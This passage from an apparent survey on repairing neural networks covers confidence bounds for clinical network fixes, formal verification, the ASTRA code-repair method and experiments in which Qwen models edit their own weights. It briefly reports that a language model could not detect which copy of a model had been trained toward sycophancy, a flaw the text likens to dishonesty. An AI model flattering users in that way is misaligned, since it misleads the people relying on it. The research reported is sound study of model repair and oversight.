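(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p·n).

This probability is 5% when p·n = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. With n = 20 million, p is 1.5 in 10 million. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, because a repair with a higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. For the two repairs with one failure each, the limit is about 2.4 in 10 million. These limits apply to one repair at a time. For all 16 to hold together with 95% confidence, the limit for a repair with no failures rises to about 2.9 in 10 million.

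The bound applies only to requests drawn the way the study drew them, spread over wide ranges of doses and volumes. It allows a repair to fail on a narrow group of cases that makes up 1 in 10 million of these requests, but that group could make up 1% of a hospital's patients. The tests also left out requests within 0.3 gray or 0.3 cubic centimetres of a threshold, where the protocol's instructions allowed disagreement. In the first round of tests, all the errors of the two worst repairs were close to a threshold.

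Two interpretability studies show what sampling can miss. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) is about networks that add up a separate contribution from each input. In one example, an input's contribution was positive at every sampled point but became negative enough between those points to reverse the decision. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) is about circuits, small parts of an image classifier that reproduce its behaviour. Circuits chosen by sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input, while verified circuits provably matched it throughout the specified region.

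The clinical repairs also had a fault that testing more requests in the original arithmetic would not have revealed. Some edits contained weights as large as 20 million. When Nusrat and Nusrat ran the repaired networks in 16-bit arithmetic, every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed. The common half-precision format can't represent numbers above 65,504, so in most of these networks the score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. REASSURE could have the same problem, because its theorems require a steepness that is "large enough".

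The language model was less reliable when there was nothing to repair. It recognized only two of five healthy networks as healthy without being pushed to give a verdict, and one unnecessary edit broke 2,018 correct decisions. Fine-tuning on 200,000 labelled requests repaired all 18 flawed networks in about three seconds each and typically broke only three decisions, though it changed nearly every parameter. A simple statistic on the weights, chosen for each type of flaw, found the same rule and threshold faults as the language model.

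Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal methods to do better on networks this small. Once someone has written the protocol as code, a complete verifier can prove that a network of 433 parameters follows it, or find a request on which the network doesn't. The proof would apply to the final weights whether gradient descent, a solver or a language model produced them. Testing is more appealing for larger networks, but it also takes longer on them. If a model takes one second to respond, 20 million responses take 231 days on one machine.

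### Repairing code models and self-editing models

Language models have also edited networks that don't make clinical decisions. Nusrat and Nusrat took their approach from Takehi and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair a network that steered a simulated car and had failed every attempt at its task. The edit changed 6,073 of 171,664 weights. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model had been trained to agree with its user. That kind of flaw is closer to dishonesty than a wrong threshold is, and fixing it would require finding it first.

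For larger models, a calculation can replace the search for new weights. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repair models that write outdated code. For instance, when a software library drops an option, a model trained before the change keeps using it. Their method, ASTRA, needs a description of the new interface and one correct solution. It runs the model on that solution and notes each position where the correct token doesn't outscore every other token by a set margin.

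ASTRA then selects feed-forward units that already have a strong effect on these leads and changes what they add to the model's internal state. Each lead is approximately linear in the changes, so a small system of linear equations gives a correction for all the failing tokens together. The solution is inexact because the changes also affect later layers and a rescaling step before the output. ASTRA therefore runs the model again and recalculates, for up to ten rounds, much as WARP does.

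Gu and colleagues tested ASTRA on three models with about one, eight and nine billion parameters. The repaired models passed the tests on their first attempt in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with 20.1% without repair and 48.4% for the best competing method. A repair took 2.7 seconds. Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models and more noticeable for the smallest.

These are test results, but ASTRA could offer a point guarantee with little extra computation. If a final run showed that the correct token scores highest at every position of the solution, greedy decoding would produce the first token correctly, which would give the second position the correct preceding text, and so on to the end. The model would then write exactly the reference solution for that prompt, as long as the arithmetic stayed the same. The guarantee would not cover other phrasings of the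 task, though ASTRA tries to improve its chances there by fitting each repair to four versions of the prompt.

A model can also edit itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights and their graded answers to mathematics problems. A model could run code on the weights, inspect its internal values and compare edited and unedited versions of itself, but it couldn't use gradients or training. One tool weakens what a weight matrix W writes in a chosen direction u, where u has length 1:

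W′ = W − α·u·uᵀ·W.

With α = 1, the matrix no longer writes anything in that direction. Smaller values leave part of it.

The 27-billion-parameter model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems. The researchers' software tested each edit on reserved practice problems before the model could submit it, and the model could then keep or discard the edit. It kept no edits in five of the first eight such sessions. The 9-billion-parameter model had no such check, and its edit reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's edits also broke it in its own tests, but it withdrew them.

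In another experiment, Fan and colleagues took a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, after which the copy could solve almost nothing. The undamaged model located the faulty matrix and wrote new values without access to the originals. It used only mathematics problems to find the repair, but the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on six collections of image tasks.

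An edit that raises average accuracy doesn't guarantee any particular answer, and it can break some that used to be correct. The test is also too small to rule out rare harm. By the same calculation as for the clinical networks, a new fault that never appeared in 490 independent problems could still affect up to 0.6% of similar ones.
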